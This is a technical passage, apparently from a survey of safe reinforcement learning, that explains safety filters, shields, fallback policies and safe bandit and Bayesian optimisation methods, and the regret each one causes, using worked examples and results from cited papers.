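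### Choosing a limit for the disturbances

A perfect filter also needs a set of states that the agent can keep safe with certainty, and random disturbances may leave no such set. Consider a drone flying towards a wall at 4 metres per second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but wind may push it towards the wall with an acceleration of up to $w$. In the worst case, it needs

$$\frac{4^2}{2(4-w)}$$

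metres to stop. This is 2.3 metres for $w = 0.5$, 4 metres for $w = 2$ and 16 metres for $w = 3.5$. Above $w = 4$, the wind can overpower the drone, and no distance from the wall is certain to be enough.

If an engineer models the wind with a normal distribution, gusts of every strength are possible, so $\Omega^*$ is empty. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that no controller can keep a system in its safe set forever under such unbounded disturbances. Even a tiny risk accumulates. If a controller makes five decisions per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 100 hours is about 83%.

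Accepting a small risk of eventual failure does not avoid the problem. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with a fixed controller, continuous dynamics, and disturbances that can take any value within a known bounded set. They prove that if a closed and bounded safe region contains no set that the system is certain never to leave once inside, the system will eventually leave the region with probability 1, wherever it starts.

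The engineer can instead assume a limit on the disturbances. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same dilemma that Krasowski and her co-authors faced with their limits on vehicle movement. A loose limit restricts the agent, and a tight one may invalidate the guarantee. If the true maximum in the drone example is 0.5 and the engineer assumes 2, the filter will force a drone approaching at 4 metres per second to brake 1.7 metres too early. The filter is perfect for the assumed wind but produces false blocks in the real wind, so margin regret returns.

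Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error with a small quadrotor learning to fly near the ground. When they switched on a fan it had not encountered before, the quadrotor could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed for the worst case. Their system avoided this by checking whether new observations still fitted its model and retreating when they did not.

Mestres and colleagues instead require safety only for a limited period and limit the risk at each step. The margin then depends on the length of that period. For a total risk of 1%, going from 25 steps to 18,000 (an hour at five decisions per second) widens the margin from 3.35 to 4.87 standard deviations if the error is normally distributed, and from 50 to about 1,340 under Cantelli's inequality.

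The theorem also doesn't apply when a limited risk of failure is allowed, because it requires the probability of failure to be zero. Margin regret can still be zero in some cases, for instance with the shields described earlier that track a risk budget.

### Filters that remember or change

The theorem assumes that the filter's decision depends only on the current state and the proposed action. Many safety rules also depend on the past. In the water-tank example, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so the current water level alone doesn't determine whether the valve may move.

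*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) handles such rules by giving each action a logical formula about the history. For example, the tank's valve may open only if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve has not closed too recently. The mask does not have to store the whole history, because at each step it can update the truth of every part of the formula from the previous step's results and the current observation.

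They prove that the agent can learn the best policy the mask permits if these results are part of its state. Including them adds true-or-false features in proportion to the length of the formulas, although the number of possible states can grow exponentially. The proof also assumes that the mask always leaves at least one action.

In one test by Varricchione and colleagues, a robot serves snacks and drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to children or second helpings to anyone. They compared the mask with a method that rewards the robot for following the rules. The masked robot learned to complete all four deliveries sooner and never broke a rule, while the other robot broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

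This result has the same limitation as the theorem for imperfect filters: "safe" means only that a policy obeys the formulas the designer wrote. If the water tank's rule used 80 litres instead of 93, the agent would still learn the best permitted policy, but that policy might be worse than the best one that is actually safe.

The convergence claim covers a filter that changes during training only if the filter eventually stops changing. If the filter uses a predictor that keeps learning from new traffic, the same proposed action in the same state may lead to waiting today and turning next month.

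### How long the long run is

The theorem guarantees that the shortfall disappears as training in the filtered environment approaches the optimum, but it gives no rate of learning, so this could take a thousand attempts or a billion. The convergence claim also depends on the chosen algorithm already having a convergence proof. Oh and colleagues name simple forms of value learning and actor-critic methods as examples, but algorithms that use large neural networks generally have no such proof.

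In their experiments, the rollout filter made learning much faster on Circle but had less effect on Goal. They suggest that driving fast around the circle often brings an untrained car close to the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts. On Goal, the direct route is often free of obstacles anyway.

These comparisons leave out the work of building the filter. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as they allowed for learning the Goal task. An engineer can reuse the filter for other tasks if the vehicle's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. The reported violations also cover only the task policy's training, so the rollout filter's count of zero excludes any crashes while the fallback policy was learning.

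## What replaces a blocked action, and what the policy learns from it

Two cars with the same safety margin can lose different amounts of return, because the loss also depends on which action the filter substitutes for a blocked one. Suppose the car from the intersection study proposes to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared and the filter blocks it. The car can still wait, accelerate at 0.5 or accelerate at 1.0. On a quiet road, these actions are worth 7, 3 and 4, as in the earlier example. Just ahead of a long column of traffic, waiting causes a long delay, and the actions are worth 1, 5 and 8.

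| Rule for the replacement | Value on a quiet road | Value ahead of a long column |
|---|---|---|
| Best remaining action | 7 | 8 |
| Nearest safe action (projection) | 4 | 8 |
| Random safe action | 4.7 on average | 4.7 on average |
| Fixed fallback: wait | 7 | 1 |

Choosing the best remaining action never loses anything here, but it requires correct values for all the safe actions and a safety check of each one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that correcting a proposed action often takes less computation, because the filter has to find only one safe action. They add that the most common corrections, a random safe action and a fixed fallback, ignore the task. Alshiekh and co-workers offered a compromise in which the agent proposes a ranked list of actions, but the designer has to fix its length in advance.

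With enough training, these differences can disappear. The theorem by Oh and colleagues holds no matter which safe action the filter substitutes, because the agent can learn to propose the best safe action itself. The choice of replacement still matters while the agent is learning, when it has trained without the filter, and when training ends before the agent reaches the optimum.

### Measuring the loss from the fallback

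Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss from a poor fallback recovery regret. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\text{RR} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[\mathbb{1}_{\text{fb}}(s)\left(V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{fb}}(s))\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{fb}}$ is the fallback policy, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{fb}}(s)$ equals 1 in states where it takes over and 0 elsewhere. The difference in the inner brackets is the value lost by following the fallback for one step and acting optimally afterwards. As before, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in $s$.

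Recovery regret is the part of the sum in the performance difference lemma that comes from states where the fallback acts. Dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives the lost return. For example, the waiting fallback loses 7 ahead of the long column. If the car spends 1% of its discounted time in such states, recovery regret is 0.07, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the lost return is 7.

A policy can have low recovery regret and still be bad. For example, a car that stays parked never triggers its filter, so its recovery regret is zero.

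Banerjee and colleagues define $V^*$ in this formula as the highest return achievable from a state, without restricting it to safe policies. If we take that definition literally, recovery regret includes some of what a policy gives up to stay safe, such as the time a robot could have saved by driving through an obstacle.

### A planner in place of the emergency stop

Banerjee and colleagues set out to improve the fallback in model predictive shielding, a kind of safety filter introduced by Osbert Bastani. The filter uses the simulation check described earlier and accepts a proposed action only if a backup policy, such as full braking, could bring the agent safely to rest from the next state. Banerjee and colleagues call such a state recoverable. If the next state is not, the backup policy takes over for that step.

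This keeps the agent safe but can leave it stuck. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind an obstacle and its policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead. The backup brakes each time, even though steering around the obstacle would be just as safe.

In the new version, a planner looks for a safe recovery that also makes progress. It searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

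while passing only through recoverable states. The sum counts the rewards over the next $n$ steps, and the learned action value $Q$ estimates everything after that. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planning horizon, but a puddle further along the right-hand route would lower the return. Because $Q$ reflects the puddle, the planner goes left. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan before the whole check begins again. If the planner finds no plan, the old backup takes over.

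Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$. Let $B$ be the largest error in $Q$ among the states $n$ steps away. Discounting reduces the effect of that error on a plan's estimated value to at most $B\gamma^n$. The planner may overrate its chosen plan by this much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le 2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m,$$

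where $a$ is the first action of the chosen plan. The term $\epsilon_m$ covers imperfect search and goes to zero as the planner examines more plans.

The proof compares the chosen plan with the best sequence of actions from $s$, which works only if that sequence was available to the planner. With an unrestricted $V^*$, it may not have been. Suppose the 5-step corridor in the earlier robot example is deadly, but the reward ignores crashes. The unrestricted optimal policy takes the corridor rather than the 12-step detour. After one step along the detour, it would turn back and reach the goal in 7 steps in total instead of 5. With that example's discount factor of 0.95, the planner's first step along the detour therefore counts as a loss of $0.95^5 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.075$, however long its horizon.

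The argument holds if every policy and plan being compared must stay in recoverable states. Restricting $V^*$ to safe policies is not quite enough, because a backup that can only brake rules out some safe states, such as those from which the robot could still swerve. The lost return is margin regret, and a longer planning horizon cannot recover it.

The bound is also weak at practical horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^n$ is still 0.95 at $n = 5$, the horizon in the main experiments, and doesn't fall to a half until $n = 69$. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with $n$, so planning that far ahead is rarely feasible. Yet when Banerjee and colleagues varied the horizon on their hardest task, five steps worked far better than one. Nine steps sped up learning but reached the same final performance as five. Better plans probably also give the agent better experience, which reduces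 the error $B$.

### Results with the same permitted actions

Both versions use the same recoverability test, so they permit the same actions and have the same margin regret. Any difference in their returns must come from what happens after an action is blocked, including the effect on learning.

Banerjee and colleagues compared them on 13 simulated tasks. In the five static tasks, only the agent moves. In the eight dynamic tasks, the agent has to pass circling obstacles or reach a goal through openings in rotating circular walls. The dynamic tasks use four layouts, each with two vehicles, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. The table shows results for six of the 13 tasks, averaged over five random seeds.

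| Task | Interventions per episode, planner | Interventions per episode, plain backup | Return, planner | Return, plain backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thick rotating walls, any direction | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two wheels | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Circling obstacles, any direction | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| One rotating wall, any direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
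| Fixed obstacle beside the route | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 8.6 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

Calculated from the paper's results table, interventions across the eight dynamic tasks average about 21 per episode with the planner and 90 with the plain backup, a reduction of 76%. The paper's text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match the table.

The planner had the higher return in seven of the eight dynamic tasks and tied in the eighth. About three quarters of the total difference came from two tasks, the thick walls and the circling obstacles, both with the vehicle that can accelerate in any direction. Among the static tasks, the two versions tied on both road-driving tasks, and the plain backup did slightly better on the hill.

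The thick walls show how a poor fallback interferes with learning. When an agent with the plain backup tried to pass through the first opening, the backup pushed it out again, so the agent gained little experience of the space inside. By the end of training, most runs could not get past the first wall. In many dynamic tasks, interventions became more frequent with training, because the agent explored less and headed straight for the goal, where the shield kept blocking it. The planner got some agents through the openings early on. Their policies were too poor to reach the centre reliably, but they could learn from being inside.

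The fixed obstacle stands beside the direct route, so a trained agent has no need of the shield, and neither version triggered it in the final tests. Recovery regret was therefore zero for both, yet the plain version earned 24 points less. Three methods without shields earned 32.8 or 32.9 on this task without a collision, so avoiding the obstacle barely reduces the return. The plain version's lower return must have come from what it learned during training. However, its results varied enormously between seeds, and five seeds are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

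The planner needs an exact model of a world without randomness. In these tasks, it can calculate where each opening will be five steps later, but no module can calculate a human driver's position that way. The planner also took an average of 0.4 seconds per intervention, which is two decision steps in the intersection study. A car at 13.4 metres per second travels 5.4 metres in that time. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor thread, so a faster version should be possible.

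### Replanning when the surroundings change

A shield may also block a policy's actions because the environment has changed since training. The predictive safety shield by Jin and colleagues handles this without retraining the policy. It checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps, so it can intervene before the last possible moment. If not, it copies the learned action values for all nearby states. It then simulates many moves using this copy, correcting each unsafe move as it would in reality, and updates the copied values from the results. The agent uses the updated values to choose its next action, so its choice accounts for corrections the shield would make later.

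Jin and colleagues tested the predictive shield in two grid worlds of 36 or 49 cells. In one, a new obstacle blocked the route the agent had learned. A plain shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop kept the agent safe but left it permanently stuck. The agent also got stuck under the predictive shield with $N = 0$. With $N = 1$, it found a way round and took 6% more steps than the shortest route on average, and with $N = 2$ it took 5% more. Part of this excess came from occasional random moves, which they included to free the agent from loops.

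In the other grid, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The plain shield was optimal because the agent stopped at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. With the predictive shield, the agent took 5% to 7% more steps, depending on $N$, and an agent retrained in the new grid took 35% more. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been better, but the plain shield would have kept the agent waiting.

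Whether stopping is a good fallback therefore depends on how long the obstruction will last, which has to be predicted. The predictive shield does not forecast the gate either. It plans as though the present obstacles will stay where they are, so it guarantees an optimal route only in static surroundings. The guarantee also requires a complete model and a horizon that covers every state the agent can reach.

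Adding moving obstacles would bring back the safety margins discussed earlier. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A planner that avoids all those cells may find no recovery except stopping, so the usefulness of a planned fallback depends on how well the planner can forecast where obstacles will move.

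### A fallback that learns to be safe

A fallback can also change the margin itself. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy that pursues reward alongside a backup policy that only minimises the probability of a safety violation. The shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action and then following the backup. If that risk is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

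As the backup improves, the estimated risk of many actions falls, so the shield permits more of them. Suppose the shield blocks any action with an estimated collision risk above 1%. It would stop a car from creeping forward if the backup would then cause a collision 3% of the time, but it would allow the same move if a better backup reduced that risk to 0.4%.

The risk estimate has to assume this safest continuation. In Recovery RL, an earlier method, the estimate instead assumes that the agent will continue its usual mixture of task actions and recoveries. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can make an action look more dangerous than it needs to be and cause unnecessary interventions.

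They prove that the task policy converges to the best policy its shield permits if there are finitely many states and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The shield can enforce the safety limit from the first step of training only if it starts with the true transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee holds with high probability, and only after enough visits to every state and action.

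The limits on individual steps still cause margin regret. To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 steps, a designer can allow 0.01% per step. An action with a risk of 0.5% is then never available, even if the agent needs it only once and takes no other risks. Goodall and Belardinelli say that dividing the risk equally among steps is typically over-conservative, and suggest carrying unused risk forward to later steps.

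The risk-budget shield described earlier, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this loss in theory, but RECREG had higher returns in four tests with known transition probabilities. Its return was 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with coloured bombs, and −21.4 against −26.0 in a media-streaming task. With the budget shield, the agent must choose both an action and how to divide its risk among all possible next states, and Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower returns to this larger choice. A shield with less margin regret can therefore produce a worse policy if it makes learning harder. In the streaming task, RECREG's extra risk may also explain some of the difference in returns, since its measured safety was 95.1% against a requirement of 96%, while the budget shield's was 99.0%.

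### Which action gets the credit

A policy trained without its filter has no reason to avoid blocked actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe the resulting "chattering", in which the controller repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit, the filter blocks them, and the machine jerks back and forth. In their tests on a small quadrotor following a set path, the policy trained without a filter followed the path poorly once they added one, while the policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

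Training with the filter raises a further problem, because after a block the learning algorithm has to assign the outcome to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the car on the quiet road still has an early, mistaken estimate of 9 for accelerating at 1.5. The filter makes it wait, and waiting is worth 7.

If the algorithm credits the executed action, the estimate for waiting correctly moves towards 7, but the estimate for accelerating at 1.5 stays at 9, so the car keeps proposing it. The error also spreads, because Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values, values each state by the highest estimate among its actions. The car will then prefer a route to this junction, which is really worth 7, over an alternative worth 8, and lose 1 even though the filter does not intervene in that choice.

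If the algorithm credits the proposed action instead, the estimate for accelerating at 1.5 falls to 7. This is the right value for proposing that action while the filter is active, and the filter can stay part of the environment, as in the theorem by Oh and colleagues. But the policy then doesn't learn that the action is dangerous. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that an algorithm must store the proposed action if it learns only from its current policy's behaviour. Algorithms that can learn from other behaviour may store either the proposed action or the filter's correction, which they treat as an expert's example.

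Goodall and Belardinelli note that a policy can get stuck if the shield lets some dangerous, high-reward actions through early in training. They argue that crediting the proposed action with the replacement's outcome does not solve this. It should eventually work with a fixed shield, because every block moves the proposed action's estimated value towards that of the replacement. But their shield keeps changing, so they correct the estimate directly. Each time the shield blocks an action, they update that action's value towards zero and separately credit the executed action with its own outcome.

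Zero is low enough only because their proof assumes rewards are never negative. If the car loses 1 point per second and waiting is worth −5, a blocked turn valued at zero looks like the best choice. The designer would need a value below any possible return, such as −101 for an endless task with one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Another way to discourage blocked proposals is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results from a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction:

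$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is small for small corrections and much larger for large ones, so it discourages proposals more strongly as they become more dangerous. In theory it does not change the best permitted policy, which never needs correcting. In practice the weight $\alpha$ affects the result, because exploration adds random variation to each proposal and a policy that aims exactly at the filter's limit will overshoot it about half the time. The penalty then pushes the policy's aim further inside the limit, which in effect adds a second margin to the filter's own.

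Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that three changes to training improved final performance in simulation and on the real quadrotor: using the filter during training, penalising its corrections, and starting every episode from a state it could keep safe. These changes also reduced chattering, sped up learning and eliminated violations during training.

### Taking the shield away

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent can learn from its shield well enough to do without it. They used a two-player version of the arcade game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. The shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocks the riskier ones.

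They compared an ordinary shield, which only blocks moves, with an "informed" shield, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked move, so the agent can learn that these moves are bad without making them. The informed shield had a strict version that blocked even slightly risky moves and another that blocked only very dangerous ones. After training an agent to play aggressively under each condition, they ran it for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

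| Training condition | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained behind an ordinary shield came to depend on it, winning 208 fewer games when it was removed. The −100 signals reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. The agent trained without any protection still played best unprotected, though it had collided many times during training.

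Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalties may come too early. The shield penalises a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent may find it harder to connect the penalty with the danger. A shielded agent also has little experience of the positions just before a crash, so if it reaches one without the shield, it has to act on value estimates that are largely guesswork.

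With the shield in place, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, and differences this small could be due to chance. Training without the shield therefore did little harm here, unlike in the quadrotor tests. But a simpler agent in the same study, also tested with the shield in place, won 96 of 100 games after shielded training and only 54 after unshielded training. That agent's estimates depended only on the distance to the next apple, so it could not represent where its opponent was.

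With a different reward that favoured collecting apples, the agent behind the strict informed shield earned slightly less during training than the one behind the lenient version. The strict shield kept it away from apples that carried even a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

If the shield blocks safe actions by mistake, penalising blocked actions also teaches the agent that those safe actions are bad. Suppose a car has learned a value of −100 for a blocked turn, and engineers then install a better predictor that permits it. The turn is really worth 10 and waiting is worth 7. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value, the car has to make the turn 35 times before the turn looks better than waiting. A car that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never make the turn, and one that tries it on 1% of its visits to the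 junction will need about 3,500 visits. Unless the engineers reset the estimates for newly permitted actions, the old margin can keep reducing the car's return long after the shield has stopped enforcing it.

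## Regret while the agent learns and its margins shrink

A safety margin need not stay fixed. As the agent collects data, its predictions improve and the margin can shrink. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy the agent follows in round $t$, where a round might be one turn at a junction or one delivery. The cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_{\text{safe}}(s_0) - V^{\pi_t}(s_0)\right).$$

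With a fixed margin, every round loses the same amount, so the total grows in proportion to $T$. But the error of an average of $t$ independent measurements typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the margin after $t$ observations is $c/\sqrt{t}$, and each unit of margin costs $\lambda$ in return, then

$$R_T \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda c}{\sqrt{t}} \le 2c\lambda\sqrt{T}.$$

The last step compares the sum with the integral of $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is $2\sqrt{T}$.

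In the heavy traffic of the earlier example, each extra second of required gap added about 5 seconds of waiting. If the margin starts at 2.5 seconds and shrinks at this rate, the total delay over 10,000 turns is at most $2 \times 2.5 \times 5 \times 100 = 2{,}500$ seconds, or 0.25 seconds per turn. A margin fixed at 2.5 seconds would add 125,000 seconds. Both figures are somewhat too low, because wide margins add more delay per second of margin than narrow ones do.

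### When the agent cannot observe what it has ruled out

This calculation assumes that every round produces measurements that help narrow the margin, but a mask can prevent the agent from getting them. A car that always waits for a 10-second gap can watch the traffic go by, but it never learns how drivers would react if it pulled out into an 8-second gap.

Suppose useful data comes only from $n$ exploratory rounds, each of which costs one unit of return. Afterwards the margin stays fixed and costs $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every remaining round. The total is then about

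$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest at $n = (T/2)^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the agent should explore for about 6,300 of them, and its total regret is about 18,900. Ignoring constant factors, regret is on the scale of $T^{2/3} = 10{,}000$, compared with $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$ if every round had produced useful data at no extra cost.

### Safe linear bandits

Both rates appear in research on bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly and its actions have no effect on later rounds. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) represents each action as a list of numbers $x$. An action has expected loss $\mu^\top x$ and is safe if $\mu^\top Bx \le b$. The agent knows $B$ and $b$ but not $\mu$. After each action, it observes a noisy loss but never the value of the constraint.

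Their algorithm starts with random actions from a small set that is safe for every value of $\mu$ considered possible. It then narrows down the plausible values of $\mu$, permits only actions that are safe for all of them, and chooses the permitted action with the lowest loss under the most favourable value. This optimism keeps regret low in an ordinary bandit because the best action is always available. Here the best safe action may still be outside the permitted set, and Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

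The size of this loss depends on whether the constraint binds at the best safe action $x^*$. Let the safety gap $\Delta = b - \mu^\top Bx^*$ be the room left between that action and the limit. A margin of $c/\sqrt{t}$ falls below $\Delta$ after $(c/\Delta)^2$ rounds and then stops excluding the best action. With $c = 1$, this takes 100 rounds for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. If the gap is zero, the margin always excludes the best action. The best safe action often lies at the limit, for instance when driving faster always earns more reward until it becomes too dangerous.

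Amani and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the gap is positive and the agent knows its size. If the gap is zero or unknown, their guarantee weakens to $T^{2/3}$. Both rates are upper bounds on this algorithm's regret. Showing that a rate is unavoidable requires a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm can guarantee less regret. For a positive gap, known lower bounds for bandits without constraints match the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. For a zero gap, Amani and colleagues left open whether another algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$.

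Later work reached $\sqrt{T}$ even when the constraint binds, but for agents that observe more. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), the agent receives a noisy measurement of each action's cost as well as its reward, and it starts with a known safe action. If that action has reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$, the highest possible reward is 1 and the cost limit is $\tau$, then regret is at most of order

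$$\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau - c_0}\right) k\sqrt{T},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions. The fraction has the same form as the earlier slack bound for a fixed margin. A safe action with a reward of 0.5 multiplies regret by 3 if its slack is 0.25, and by 11 if its slack is 0.05.

The agent does not need a separate exploration phase because it can approach a promising action gradually. If it cannot yet certify that action as safe, it takes an action on the line between the known safe action and the promising one, as far out as the current margin allows. This earns part of the extra reward and measures the cost along that line, so the agent can go further next time.

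The method needs such intermediate actions. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if every action must be safe and the actions are unrelated, the problem has no solution, because repeating the safe action provides no information about the others. A choice between turning and waiting is close to this case. Pacchiano and colleagues also note that their rate does not automatically carry over to the setting of Amani and colleagues, so it does not settle that open question.

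In a related problem, however, the slower rate came from the algorithm. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) lets an adversary choose a new loss function in every round and proves a $T^{2/3}$ regret bound without constraint violations. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) removes the exploration phase and reaches $\sqrt{T}$ under the same assumptions. Its algorithm selects an action from an optimistic estimate of the safe set, then scales the action back until it is certainly safe. Hutchinson and Alizadeh had developed this idea with Turan in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023).

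If the agent may exceed the limit slightly while learning, it no longer needs a known safe action. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) gives an algorithm of this kind whose regret and total violation both grow like $\sqrt{T}$, without the factor for slack. It also cites a lower bound showing that at least one of the two must grow that fast, whatever the problem. An agent cannot offset a violation by being extra careful later, because both totals count only the rounds that fall short. Over a million rounds, total violation would be on the scale of 1,000 units, which may be acceptable for wear on a machine but not for collisions.

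### The best action the agent can safely reach

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for problems where costs need not be linear. It assumes only that similar actions have similar results. It models the reward and safety functions as Gaussian processes, which give a prediction and an uncertainty for every action. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that decisions in this setting do not change the state. An action is usually a choice of settings, such as those of a robot's controller.

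*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that certifies an action as safe once the lower confidence bound on its safety is above the required threshold. Among the certified actions, it identifies potential maximisers, which might be the best, and potential expanders, which might allow it to certify further actions. It tries the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats until it can neither expand the safe set nor improve the result.

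The algorithm can only certify actions close to those it already knows to be safe. Let $h(a)$ be the safety value of action $a$, with zero as the threshold. Suppose $h$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and the agent can measure it to within $\delta$. From a certified action $a'$, the agent can certify $a$ if

$$h(a') - \delta - M\,|a - a'| \ge 0.$$

Repeating this step until it adds nothing gives the reachable safe set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses a more general version of this definition and proves that its algorithm finds the best action within that set.

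Better actions may lie outside the region the agent can certify as safe. Suppose a drone's controller is safe at settings up to 4 and from 6 upwards, but unstable in between. The best setting earns 60 per flight in the lower region and 90 in the upper one. To certify setting 6 from some $a'$ below 4, the agent would need $h(a') \ge \delta + M(6 - a')$. But $h$ is zero at 4 and changes by at most $M$ per unit, so $h(a')$ is at most $M(4 - a')$, which is too small. The agent can therefore never certify the upper region, however many flights it makes in the lower one.

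*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) measures cumulative regret against the best action in the reachable set, so the drone's average regret can fall to zero while it loses 30 on every flight. This is a fair test of the algorithm, since no agent with the same initial knowledge could have crossed the gap without risk. But the measure doesn't include the value of the missing knowledge. If an engineer could prove from the drone's physics that setting 6 is safe, the return would rise by 30 per flight.

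An agent can also cross the gap by risking an unsafe trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) tests safety with an upper confidence bound, which lets it search separate safe regions. But its guarantee is much weaker, because whenever this bound is above the model's central prediction, the guaranteed probability that a trial is safe is below 50%.

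Even within a single region, the actions that reveal the most about the safety boundary may earn little reward. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, give this as a key reason why low cumulative regret is hard to achieve in this setting. They prove that average regret can fall to zero if safety changes in only one direction as one variable increases, for example if driving more slowly is never more dangerous, so that no unsafe speed lies between two safe ones.

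The safety of these methods depends on the assumed limit $M$, or on a similar bound on the function's irregularity. If the true function changes faster than assumed, the agent may certify dangerous actions as safe. SafeOpt measures irregularity by the function's norm, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently have no way to ensure a bound on this norm in practice. Assuming a larger $M$ is safer but slows expansion, since doubling $M$ halves the distance the agent can extend the safe set from any one action.

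### Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety

In full reinforcement learning, the agent must also learn how its actions change the state. Many algorithms consider all the models of the environment that fit the data so far. They use a favourable model to estimate reward, so that the agent tries promising policies, and an unfavourable one to check safety. DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, works this way for small problems with a finite number of states.

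*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier methods usually expand the set of safe policies first and pursue reward afterwards. The ActSafe algorithm (As and colleagues, 2025), for example, ignores reward while it explores. Its guarantee covers only simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy. An agent that gets no reward for 1,000 episodes and then finds the best safe policy has zero simple regret, but its cumulative regret is 1,000 times that policy's return.

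Their own algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward from the start. It begins with a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which also serves as the fallback. The safety requirement is that the expected discounted cost of an episode stays within a budget $b$. At each step, the agent may take its proposed action if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < b.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the conservative policy afterwards. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent may take an action that would add an estimated 5, but if the action would add an estimated 7, the conservative policy acts instead. The estimate includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, which works as a safety margin and shrinks as the model improves.

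SOOPER trains its policy in episodes simulated by the learned model. An episode ends when the conservative policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better without one. A fixed penalty, such as the −100 in the Snake experiment, can teach the agent to avoid a takeover even when the takeover would earn more. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states improves the policy and lets the agent certify more actions.

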